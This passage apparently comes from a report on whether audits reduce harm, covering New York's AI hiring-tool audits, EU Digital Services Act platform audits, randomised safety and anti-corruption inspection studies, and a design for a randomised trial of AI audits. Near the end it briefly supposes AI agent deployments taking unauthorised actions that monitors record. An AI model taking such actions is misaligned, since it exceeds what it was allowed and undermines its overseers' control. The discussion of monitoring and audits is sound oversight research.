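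By November 2024, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, had found 116 audits in 44 reports posted by 31 organisations. In 53 percent of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. Wright and colleagues found that only nine of 386 ratios were low, but the two findings can be consistent because each audit compares many groups. If 2.3 percent of ratios are low, as in Wright and colleagues' sample, and they occur at random, an audit with 30 ratios has about an even chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.977³⁰ ≈ 0.50).

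The audits may also have missed disparities. In 83 percent of them, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how low each ratio could be under the extreme assumption that all the unknown applicants belonged to the group in question, and found that 70 percent could fall below 0.8. When they assumed that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, the figure was 28 percent. Some auditors generated scores with a random-number function instead of using real applicants, so those audits could not have found bias in the tool.

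Nobody can tell from these reports whether employers fixed anything. The researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Without version numbers, they could not tell whether a different ratio came from a better tool, different applicants or a new way of selecting the data.

### Enforcement in New York

The New York State Comptroller examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025 and called it ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75 percent of the Comptroller's test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline never reached the department in charge. City staff had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

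The true record is probably worse, because the sample of 32 companies left out employers who ignored the law entirely. Academics and campaigners had identified those companies by their published audits.

The city accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another, as Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. It promised to handle complaints better, check that employers repeat their audits each year and ask for demonstrations of the tools. But it saw no evidence of widespread violations, and declined to look for employers nobody had complained about or to study why so few people complain. Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting, sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement. Their doubts about relying on complaints still seem right, since applicants rarely learn that software rejected them.

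The law did change some employers' behaviour. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some stopped using the tools altogether, even though the city was not enforcing the law. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it still used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Whether applicants benefited depends on what replaced the software, since human recruiters also discriminate and the law doesn't require anyone to audit them. None of these studies compared outcomes for applicants in New York with those in similar cities, so the law's effect on discrimination is unknown.

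### Yearly audits of online platforms in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act avoids New York's problem of scope because the European Commission names each platform and search engine that must have a yearly audit. Nineteen services published their first audits at the end of 2024. Large accounting firms did most of these audits. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) lists EY as the auditor of Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, KPMG for TikTok and Deloitte for LinkedIn. X chose a consultancy, FTI Consulting. Birhane and colleagues would class all of these firms as internal auditors because they work under contract for the company they examine.

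KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |
| Conclusions on single obligations: negative | 11% | 6% |
| Conclusions on single obligations: positive, with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Conclusions on single obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |

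Counts of negative opinions in the first round differ slightly. Compact's *From regulation to reality* gives 18 out of 19, whereas KPMG's percentage corresponds to 16, plus two reports that gave no overall opinion. Compact probably counted those two as negative.

An overall "negative" opinion shows little about how badly a service did, because an auditor may give one to a service that failed only a few obligations. In 2025, X received one without failing any obligation, because the Commission was still investigating it. The figures for individual obligations are more informative and suggest that platforms improved. But KPMG has an interest in showing that these audits work, and four of the services in the second round were new. The figures also leave out obligations on which the auditor reached no conclusion, since the three percentages for each year add up to 100. Facebook, Instagram and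 Zalando had the largest shares of those obligations.

A company whose audit is not fully positive has a month to adopt a reply setting out what it will change, and must publish it within three months of receiving the audit report. If it rejects a recommendation, it must explain why and describe any alternative. Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) is one of these replies. This duty to reply publicly goes further than any duty that applies to findings about frontier models, but someone still has to test whether the promised changes work.

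The second round of audits gave mixed evidence that platforms had fixed earlier problems. Auditors gave no negative opinions on the rules for recommender systems, the software that chooses what users see, after giving some the year before. Platforms most often failed the duty to promptly tell people who reported content what the platform had decided and how to appeal. Auditors gave a negative opinion on this duty in 43 percent of reports, and KPMG saw "limited evidence of durable remediation" in this area.

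### What the platform auditors left out

Fewer negative opinions are a good sign only if the auditors checked thoroughly. Holznagel, who read most of the first reports, found that EY had reached no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, and KPMG had reached none on six for TikTok. These provisions included the duties to assess and reduce risks to society and to protect children. The firms explained that the Commission was investigating those subjects and might find contrary evidence. The Commission was also investigating X, but FTI Consulting audited X's risk assessments anyway and reported that it had seen no evidence that X carried them out robustly.

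EY also declined to interpret the law. For example, the Act requires platforms to decide appeals "without undue delay". Facebook defined this as 72 hours, and EY used that definition. An audit done this way can show whether a company follows its own rules, but not whether those rules comply with the law. In its reports, EY gave no assurance about the design or operation of the platforms' algorithms, and KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements. The clean results for recommender systems in 2025 therefore deserve less weight, unless auditors tested more thoroughly by then.

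Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, compared how the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok covered recommender systems, advertising to children and advertising based on sensitive data. Auditors had tested the same legal duty in very different ways, with little technical depth. They followed a general assurance standard that draws on financial auditing, where an auditor inspects documents, interviews managers and watches a procedure at one moment. These methods suit a process such as invoice approval better than a feed that reacts to each user.

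Documents can also be wrong. Solarova and colleagues cite a study in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34 percent of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented. An auditor who only checked whether TikTok offers explanations would have missed this, but scripted accounts exposed it. The researchers want auditors to use such accounts routinely.

The Commission's own investigations offer a partial check on the auditors. In the second round, no auditor gave any platform a negative opinion on researchers' access to data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing that access. The count of negative opinions would not have warned a reader of this problem, but the audits may not have given false assurance. An auditor may have declined to conclude on the subject, or may have examined a different period from the Commission.

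A third round came out in late 2026. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes a searchable library of the documents, which should make it easier to follow a finding from year to year. ChatGPT will also be audited after its extra duties begin, around the turn of the year. None of the opinions measures whether, for example, fewer teenagers now see videos that promote eating disorders. Evidence on harm itself has to come from outside AI.

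### Experiments with inspections and government audits

California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4 percent more at the inspected workplaces (95 percent confidence interval roughly 2 to 16 percent), and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent more. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment or drove firms out of business.

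The researchers counted injuries from insurance claims instead of employers' own logs. This matters because an inspection can make an employer keep its log more carefully, so recorded injuries could rise even as the workplace got safer. A study of AI audits would face the same problem if it relied on companies' incident reports.

A later study by the same three researchers, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), used random inspections across the United States. Each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9 percent reduction. The researchers estimated that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces where inspections would help most.

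The prospect of an audit can also reduce misuse of money before the audit takes place. Benjamin Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. A project normally had about a 4 percent chance of a government audit, but officials in randomly chosen areas learned before construction started that an audit was certain. Engineers later dug samples out of the finished roads, estimated what each road should have cost, and compared this with the accounts. About 28 percent of the spending was missing in villages with the usual audit risk, and the certainty of an audit cut this by about 8 percentage points.

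Some of the misconduct changed form, as officials who expected an audit gave more of the paid work to their relatives, which an auditor of the accounts would be less likely to notice. Olken also tested a cheaper approach, inviting more villagers to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, but on average it had little effect. New York similarly relies on the public to make employers comply, and applicants can see much less of a hiring tool than villagers can see of a road.

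**More inspections are not always enough to reduce harm.** *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes an experiment in which Gujarat's regulator roughly doubled its inspections of a random half of 960 industrial plants. Those plants complied only slightly more often, and their average emissions did not detectably fall.

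The researchers think this happened because the regulator punished only extreme polluters, and the extra inspections, which were assigned at random, seldom reached them. Inspectors who chose their own targets already visited the worst plants more often. The researchers used a model of the regulator's behaviour to estimate that inspections at the inspectors' discretion would cut pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random. In the same state, changing how auditors were chosen, paid and checked did reduce emissions. A government that only requires more AI audits may therefore achieve little if auditors examine the wrong systems or no one acts on their findings.

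Evidence from Brazil also suggests that consequences matter. The federal government used a public lottery to choose which towns' accounts to audit. Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan found in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2018) that an earlier audit reduced later corruption by 8 percent and made legal action against a town's officials about 20 percent more likely. They attribute most of the reduction to officials' fear of legal consequences.

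The evidence that publicity alone reduces harm is weaker. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display their hygiene grades, and an influential study credited the policy with cutting hospital admissions for food poisoning by about 20 percent. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined the data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). They found that a salmonella outbreak before the policy began had distorted the comparison, and they found no convincing evidence that the grades had improved public health. The tables of impact ratios published from AI audits are much harder to find and understand than a grade in a restaurant window.

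### How far the results carry over to AI

The inspections that worked had several things in common. Researchers could count the harm, the inspected object changed slowly, a bad result had consequences, and there were hundreds of similar sites to compare. AI systems differ widely on all of these:

| | Hiring tools | Hospital prediction tools | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone count the harm? | Partly. Pass rates are countable, but employers don't learn how rejected applicants would have performed. | Mostly. Records show who fell ill and who died. | Rarely. The worst outcomes may never have happened yet. |
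| Does the system stay the same? | A vendor or employer can change it at any time. | Versions last for years, but patients and settings vary. | Major new models arrive every few months. |
| Does a bad result have consequences? | New York can fine an employer for not having an audit, but not for a low ratio. | Doctors can stop using the tool, and patients can sue. | Illinois can fine a developer up to $3 million for later violations. |
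| How many similar sites are there? | Probably thousands | Hundreds of hospitals | About six companies |

Hospital AI tools most resemble the California workplaces. Hiring tools are used at enough sites, but New York's law lacks the consequences that seem to have mattered in Gujarat and Brazil. Frontier developers are a weak comparison in every respect. For any developer the audit requirement covers, the largest Illinois fine would be at most 0.6 percent of yearly revenue, although a public finding might cost the company more in lost customers.

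AI systems change faster than workplace machinery, and this may be the most serious difference between AI audits and workplace inspections. A guard that an inspector orders for a saw protects workers for years. Brundage and colleagues warn that parts of an AI audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and a repair can be just as short-lived if the company replaces the model. But some AI audits could have larger effects than workplace inspections. A vendor that corrects its hiring software can deliver the correction to every customer at once, whereas the guard protects people at only one saw.

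Comparing how other industries organise their audits can't settle whether required audits reduce harm. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, examines nine auditing systems, from aircraft certification to cybersecurity at nuclear plants. Governments tended to do more of the auditing themselves in industries with severe risks, sensitive information and few companies. The researchers conclude from this that public bodies should help to run the most safety-critical tests of advanced AI. But they did not measure whether any of the nine systems reduced harm, and they assume that an arrangement works if it suits the industry's conditions.

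### A randomised trial of AI audits

A city or state could find out directly whether audits of hiring tools work. It would first need a register of the tools in use, because the 31 organisations with published audits in New York are far too few. The trial could then run as follows:

1. The regulator defines a serious fault in advance, for example an impact ratio below 0.8 that chance is unlikely to explain.
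2. It draws lots to decide which employers have an audit this year and which wait until next year.
3. Auditors whom the employers neither choose nor pay examine the first group's tools. Employers have to repair any serious fault by a set date.
4. All employers in both groups keep the same records of scores, decisions and tool versions.
5. After a year, a separate team tests the tools in both groups in the same way, without knowing which employers had an audit.
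6. The researchers compare the two groups as originally drawn, including employers that dropped their tools or refused to cooperate.

Making some employers wait is fair if there aren't enough auditors to examine them all at once. The separate team should not test the waiting group at the start, since testing them would itself be an audit.

Including employers that dropped their tools matters because those with the worst software may have abandoned it after being selected for an audit, and excluding them would make it look as if the audits had fixed the software. But an employer that drops its tool then counts as having no faulty software, even if its recruiters are more biased than the software was. The researchers should therefore also compare applicants' pass rates through each employer's whole hiring process.

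The number of deployments needed depends on the size of the effect. Suppose 10 percent of tools have a serious fault without audits and 6 percent with them. Researchers usually test at the 5 percent level and want an 80 percent chance (the "power") of detecting a real effect. The number in each group is then approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.10 and p₂ is 0.06, while 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5 percent level and the 80 percent power. The result is about 720 deployments in each group, or 1,440 in all. Smaller effects need many more:

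| Share of tools with a serious fault | Deployments needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Falls from 10% to 5% | About 430 |
| Falls from 10% to 6% | About 720 |
| Falls from 10% to 8% | About 3,200 |
| Falls from 10% to 9.06%, the same proportion as injuries in California | About 15,000 |

If AI audits work only as well as safety inspections, a trial of 1,440 tools would probably miss the effect. The California study detected an effect with 818 workplaces because it counted injuries over several years, which gives more information than a single yes or no for each site. A trial of hiring tools could similarly gain precision by measuring the size of each disparity or the number of applicants it affected.

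Tools at the same employer also tend to share faults, which increases the sample needed. If each employer has ten deployments and the correlation between them is 0.2, the required sample is multiplied by a design effect of 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so each group would need about 2,000 deployments at 200 employers.

When an audit at one employer leads a shared vendor to correct its software, employers in the waiting group get the correction too, so the trial would understate the benefit of audits. Drawing lots among vendors would prevent this, but Gerchick and colleagues found only 22 vendors in the New York audits. A practical compromise is to draw lots among employers, focus on faults that employers control, such as pass marks, and track the vendors' corrections separately.

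With more participants, the regulator could test which part of an audit matters. To measure deterrence, it could tell one group that an audit is certain and another that the chance is 4 percent, as in Indonesia. It could also publish the results for some employers and fine others for leaving faults unrepaired. Each additional group would need at least 720 more deployments.

Hospitals are fewer but keep much better records of harm. A health system could introduce audits of its prediction tools at different hospitals in random order, then compare how many patients received late treatment before and after audits began at each one. Every hospital would eventually have an audit, so none would have to go without one for the trial.

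### Why frontier developers need other methods

Nobody could run this trial on frontier developers, because there are too few of them. Six companies signed the White House accord, and there are only 20 ways to divide six companies into two groups of three. The best possible result would be for all three audited companies to do better than all three others. But a split that complete, in either direction, would arise by chance 10 percent of the time, which misses the usual 5 percent standard. Counting each company's models separately would not help much, because models from the same company share staff, training methods and safeguards.

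Researchers could still run a randomised trial within a company. Each month, evaluators could examine a random selection of the company's internal AI agent deployments, while automatic monitors record unauthorised actions in all of them. If these actions became less common in the examined deployments than in the others, the examinations probably helped. However, teams would talk to each other, so the unexamined deployments might also improve, which would hide part of the effect.

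A trial could test whether audits reduce misbehaviour that happens every week, but disasters are too rare to study this way. To detect a fall in yearly risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, a trial would need about 470,000 deployments in each group.
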